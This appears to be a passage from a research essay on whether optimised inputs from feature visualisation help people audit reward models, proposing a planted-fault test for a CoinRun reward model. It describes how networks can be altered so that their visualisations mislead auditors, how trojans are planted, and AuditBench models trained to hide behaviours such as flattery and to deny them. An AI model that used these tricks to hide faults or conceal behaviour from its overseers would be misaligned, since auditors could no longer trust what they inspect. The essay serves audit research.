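Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the earlier task of choosing between two photographs. They replaced the strongly activating references with pictures from the middle of the activation range, which give almost no information about the feature. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, apparently because they used the weakly activating references to rule out what the feature did not respond to. Elimination may explain part of the 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues reported. It is unlikely to explain the advantage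 of photographs over optimised images, which also appeared when participants saw one strongly activating reference and no weakly activating ones.

Colin and colleagues had 377 people either click where a feature would be active in a new photograph or describe the feature in words. Everyone saw an optimised image alongside nine photographs and heat maps, so the results don't show what the optimised image contributed. Of the six networks, people were most confident about DINOv2's features but located them least accurately, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy.

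For reward models, these experiments suggest that the highest-scoring real transitions should be the standard comparison for any optimised input. But all the test pictures were photographs or partly covered photographs, and an audit of a reward model also has to cover situations missing from the recorded transitions. None of the experiments measured whether optimised images help people predict a network's response to unusual inputs, which is where such images could help most.

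### Clearer pictures through better regularisation

One reply to these results is that the older experiments used a method from 2017 and newer methods produce clearer pictures. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for a picture that produces the same distribution of activity in several layers as a set of real reference images, instead of maximising the activation. For each channel, the program sorts the activations for the new picture and for the references, then reduces the differences between the sorted lists. A pattern repeated all over the picture would produce too many high activations, so the search avoids it. The program can also weight each activation by its relevance to the target neuron, for example to keep the grass behind a bird out of the picture for a beak detector.

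Participants in a 58-person study described VITAL's pictures more accurately than those from earlier methods. CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, recognised the right class in 67% of the pictures VITAL made for one classifier, compared with 13% for MACO and 69% for real photographs.

These results measure whether people and CLIP recognise the class, which is easier when the search copies statistics from pictures of that class. The classifier might rely on something in those pictures other than what people and CLIP recognise. The user study also compared VITAL only with other optimisation methods, not with the reference photographs.

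Görgün and colleagues criticise generative priors for what the generator may add, but reference images cause a similar problem. For a CoinRun reward model, the reference images would be high-reward transitions, which show the coin next to the wall. The relevance weights might remove a wall that the model ignores, but the search would still avoid anything unlike the references, including noise. This kind of regularisation makes optimised inputs clearer by making them more like dataset examples, so they are also less likely to reveal anything new.

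### Changing the pictures but not the behaviour

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered networks so that their optimised images became misleading while their responses to photographs stayed almost the same. Suppose that one unit, with activation *F*, responds to feathers and another, with activation *D*, responds to donuts. The researchers trained a small classifier whose output *E* is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a picture produced by feature visualisation. In outline, they then built a new unit with the activation

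$$A = \max\left(0,\; F - k(1 - E)\right) + \max\left(0,\; D - kE\right)$$

where *k* is a very large number. For a photograph, *E* is 1, the second term is zero and the unit responds to feathers. A search that starts from noise has *E* = 0, so it follows only the gradient of the donut unit and ends with a picture of a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues altered Inception V1 so that optimising an image for any unit in its last layer produced another unit's picture. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Their second method needs no classifier and instead adds units that stay at zero for ordinary photographs but become active at the much higher activations that optimisation reaches. In one layer of another network, all 512 units then produced nearly the same picture, and accuracy did not change.

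A developer could use such tricks to hide a reward model's fault from an outside auditor. The tricks would probably work less well against a search over a generator's codes, because that search starts from a plausible picture. But a developer who knew which generator the auditor used could train the classifier to recognise the generator's output.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered Inception V1, comparing the units activated by each class's optimised image with those activated by photographs of that class. They scaled similarity so that 1 is the level for two photographs of the same class and 0 is the level for photographs of different classes. Similarity stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. They conclude that optimised images do not explain how the network processes natural ones.

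The same check would work for a reward model, with rewarded and unrewarded transitions in place of the two classes. A low similarity would show that the optimised input doesn't explain the rewards in ordinary play. But the input could still expose a serious fault, because an agent that can produce it gets the high reward whichever units are involved.

### What the two extremes reveal about a function

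Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from optimised inputs alone. Let *f* be a function whose input entries and output all lie between 0 and 1. A viewer learns which inputs give the lowest and highest outputs, and what those outputs are, and must then predict *f*(*x*) for any other input.

Guessing halfway between the highest and lowest outputs is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem shows that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error. For every neural network *f*, there is another network with the same two extremes for which the viewer's rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input. The viewer can't even reliably tell whether an output is closer to the highest or the lowest. The same holds if the viewer knows that the function is monotonic, meaning that raising an input never lowers the output.

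An invented example shows why even simple functions cause trouble. Let $x_1$ measure contact with the coin and $x_2$ how much of the wall is in view, and suppose that the predicted reward is

$$f(x) = w x_1 + (1 - w) x_2$$

The reward for touching a coin with no wall in view is *w*. For any *w* between 0 and 1, the lowest reward is 0, with neither coin nor wall, and the highest is 1, with both. The optimised input therefore looks the same whether *w* is 0.95 and the reward model is nearly correct, or *w* is 0.05 and the model is badly wrong.

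In Geirhos and colleagues' analysis, the extremes are enough for accurate prediction only if the function is constant or a linear function of a single number. Knowing that the output changes slowly with the input helps a little, but only if it changes very slowly.

The theorem shows that no guarantee can hold for every network in these classes. Optimised images may still be informative about typical networks, and Borowski and colleagues' participants did learn something from them. The theorem also assumes that the viewer has only the two extremes. In the example, a viewer who could remove the wall from the optimised input and run the model again would learn *w* immediately.

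Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using feature visualisation to explore rather than to confirm, and always combining it with other methods such as dataset samples, although someone could manipulate those too. Many defenders of the method similarly regard optimised images as a source of hypotheses. For example, Filan's images led him to try random noise. To find out how often such hypotheses lead to a real fault, researchers need networks whose faults they already know.

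### Searching for planted faults

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults, known as trojans, in an image classifier. Each trojan makes the classifier give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears. They did this by altering or relabelling between about one in 3,000 and one in 1,500 of the training images for each trojan, then training the network for two more epochs.

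| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the picture | a smiley face leads to "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Style of the whole picture | elephant skin leads to "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| Object already in the photograph | a fork leads to "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

Nine methods then produced images meant to reveal the triggers. For each method, 100 people looked at its ten best images for each trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods.

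No single method led people to the right trigger more than half the time on average. Searches that adjust waves, like Filan's first search, were among the worst. Two of the best methods used an image generator to optimise a patch that made the classifier give the chosen wrong answer when pasted into photographs of other things. A similar method that optimised the patch's pixels directly was less successful, which suggests that the generator helped. People who saw all the images together did best, but not by a statistically significant margin. Nobody reliably found the style triggers.

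Saliency methods did poorly on a related test, even though they were given pictures that already contained the trigger. Most of the 16 methods had trouble doing better than a simple edge detector.

A competition on the same benchmark brought some progress. According to Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, a team that fine-tuned an image generator beat the previous best average of 49%. Entrants also looked for four secret trojans triggered by objects, and two of the five entries identified all four. One was from the same team, and the other entrant measured how sensitive the network was to a long list of named concepts, then picked out those that affected an unaltered network much less. Style triggers remained hard to find.

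Another team found that maximising a class's score tended to produce the class's ordinary features and hide the trojan. Reward models have the same problem, because the search may end with a picture of a real coin before it reveals any fault. A possible remedy, based on the patch methods, is to search for things that raise the predicted reward when added to an unrewarded transition, while penalising anything that looks like a coin.

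Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues point out that trojans tend to create unusually strong associations, and the competition report calls the benchmark a "basic sanity check". The eight options also made the task easier, since real auditors don't get a list that contains the answer.

Recent work applies the idea to language models. *AuditBench* (2026) consists of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, and to deny it when asked. An automated investigator did best with tools that only send the model prompts and read its answers, although tools that look inside the network sometimes helped. The investigator's success depended heavily on how the developers had planted the behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures each tool by how much better the same investigator does with it than without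 it, but cautions that an improvement on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones.

### How to build such a test for a reward model

No published study appears to have tested optimised inputs this way on a game's reward model. CoinRun would be a good place to start, because the correct reward of any transition is easy to determine. The table gives faults of several kinds that researchers could plant:

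| Fault | How to plant it | Why it may be hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Undeserved reward | label a step as 10 when the figure stands on a rare purple crate | the coin competes with it in the search |
| Combination | do the same only when an enemy is next to the crate | neither object has any effect alone |
| Shortcut | train only on coins beside the wall, with correct labels | no label is wrong |
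| Missing reward | label a step as 0 when the figure reaches the coin from below | a search for high reward moves away from it |
| Overall appearance | add 5 whenever the background has a green tint | people rarely found style triggers |

The CoinRun shortcut resembles the one in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), where the correct answer to every training question was option A. The reward was right on every example, but only a test with the answers in random positions could show whether a model had learned to solve the problems or to pick A. The equivalent test in CoinRun would put coins in random places.

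The test would then have five steps.

1. **Train the networks.** Train several networks with each fault and as many without any. Results vary between training runs, so one network per fault is not enough. *AuditBench* suggests planting each fault in more than one way, for example by training from scratch on faulty labels and by fine-tuning a sound network.
2. **Confirm the faults.** Edit transitions to check that each network has learned its fault, and report how strongly. Otherwise, people might fail to find a fault that is not there. A network with Filan's design adds up scores from small patches, so it could learn the combination only if the crate and the enemy fit into one patch. The error on ordinary transitions should stay about the same as for the sound networks.
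3. **Produce the inputs.** Fix the search settings in advance and give every method the same number of pictures. Train one generator on recordings that include the purple crates and another on recordings that don't. If people find the fault only with the first generator, the method depends on someone having recorded the situation already.
4. **Divide people into groups.** One group sees random real transitions with their predicted rewards, and another the highest-scoring real transitions. Other groups see unoptimised samples from the generator, inputs optimised without a prior, inputs optimised with the generator, or a mixture of optimised inputs and real transitions.
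5. **Ask three questions.** Participants first say whether the reward model has a fault, then describe it in their own words. Finally, they predict which of two new transitions has the higher predicted reward, including some pairs in which the fault changes the answer. Raters who don't know which group a description came from judge whether it is correct.

The sound networks are needed to measure false alarms. Suppose people detect the fault in 60% of faulty networks but also report a fault in 40% of sound ones. If half the networks are faulty, 60% of the reports are correct. If only one network in ten is faulty, which may be more realistic, only about 14% are correct. Casper and colleagues' multiple-choice questions could not measure false alarms, because every question had a trojan to find.

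The number of participants needed depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. If each person judges one network, a test needs about 100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 40% to 60% correct at the usual 5% significance level. An increase from 45% to 55% takes nearly 400. The method in *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) lowers the cost of checking descriptions against many inputs by choosing the most informative inputs to show raters and combining their answers statistically. It cut the estimated cost of one large study of vision neurons from $108,000 to $720.

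The size of the undeserved reward should also vary. A purple crate worth 10 may appear in an optimised picture as readily as a coin, but one worth 2 may never appear, even though an agent might still collect the smaller reward if it could do so on every step. Training an agent on each faulty reward model would show which faults change behaviour, so the test can give those more weight.

For a chatbot's reward model, the test would use pairs of answers instead of transitions. Studies cited by He and colleagues found that real reward models relied on superficial features that had little to do with an answer's quality. Planting such features would be more realistic than inventing an arbitrary trigger word.

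Filan's networks could supply natural faults for comparison. They give high rewards to noise and fail to reward a coin above the figure. Nobody planted these errors, but the correct answers are known. If people find most of the purple crates but neither of these errors, their success with planted faults would be weak evidence that they could find faults in real audits.
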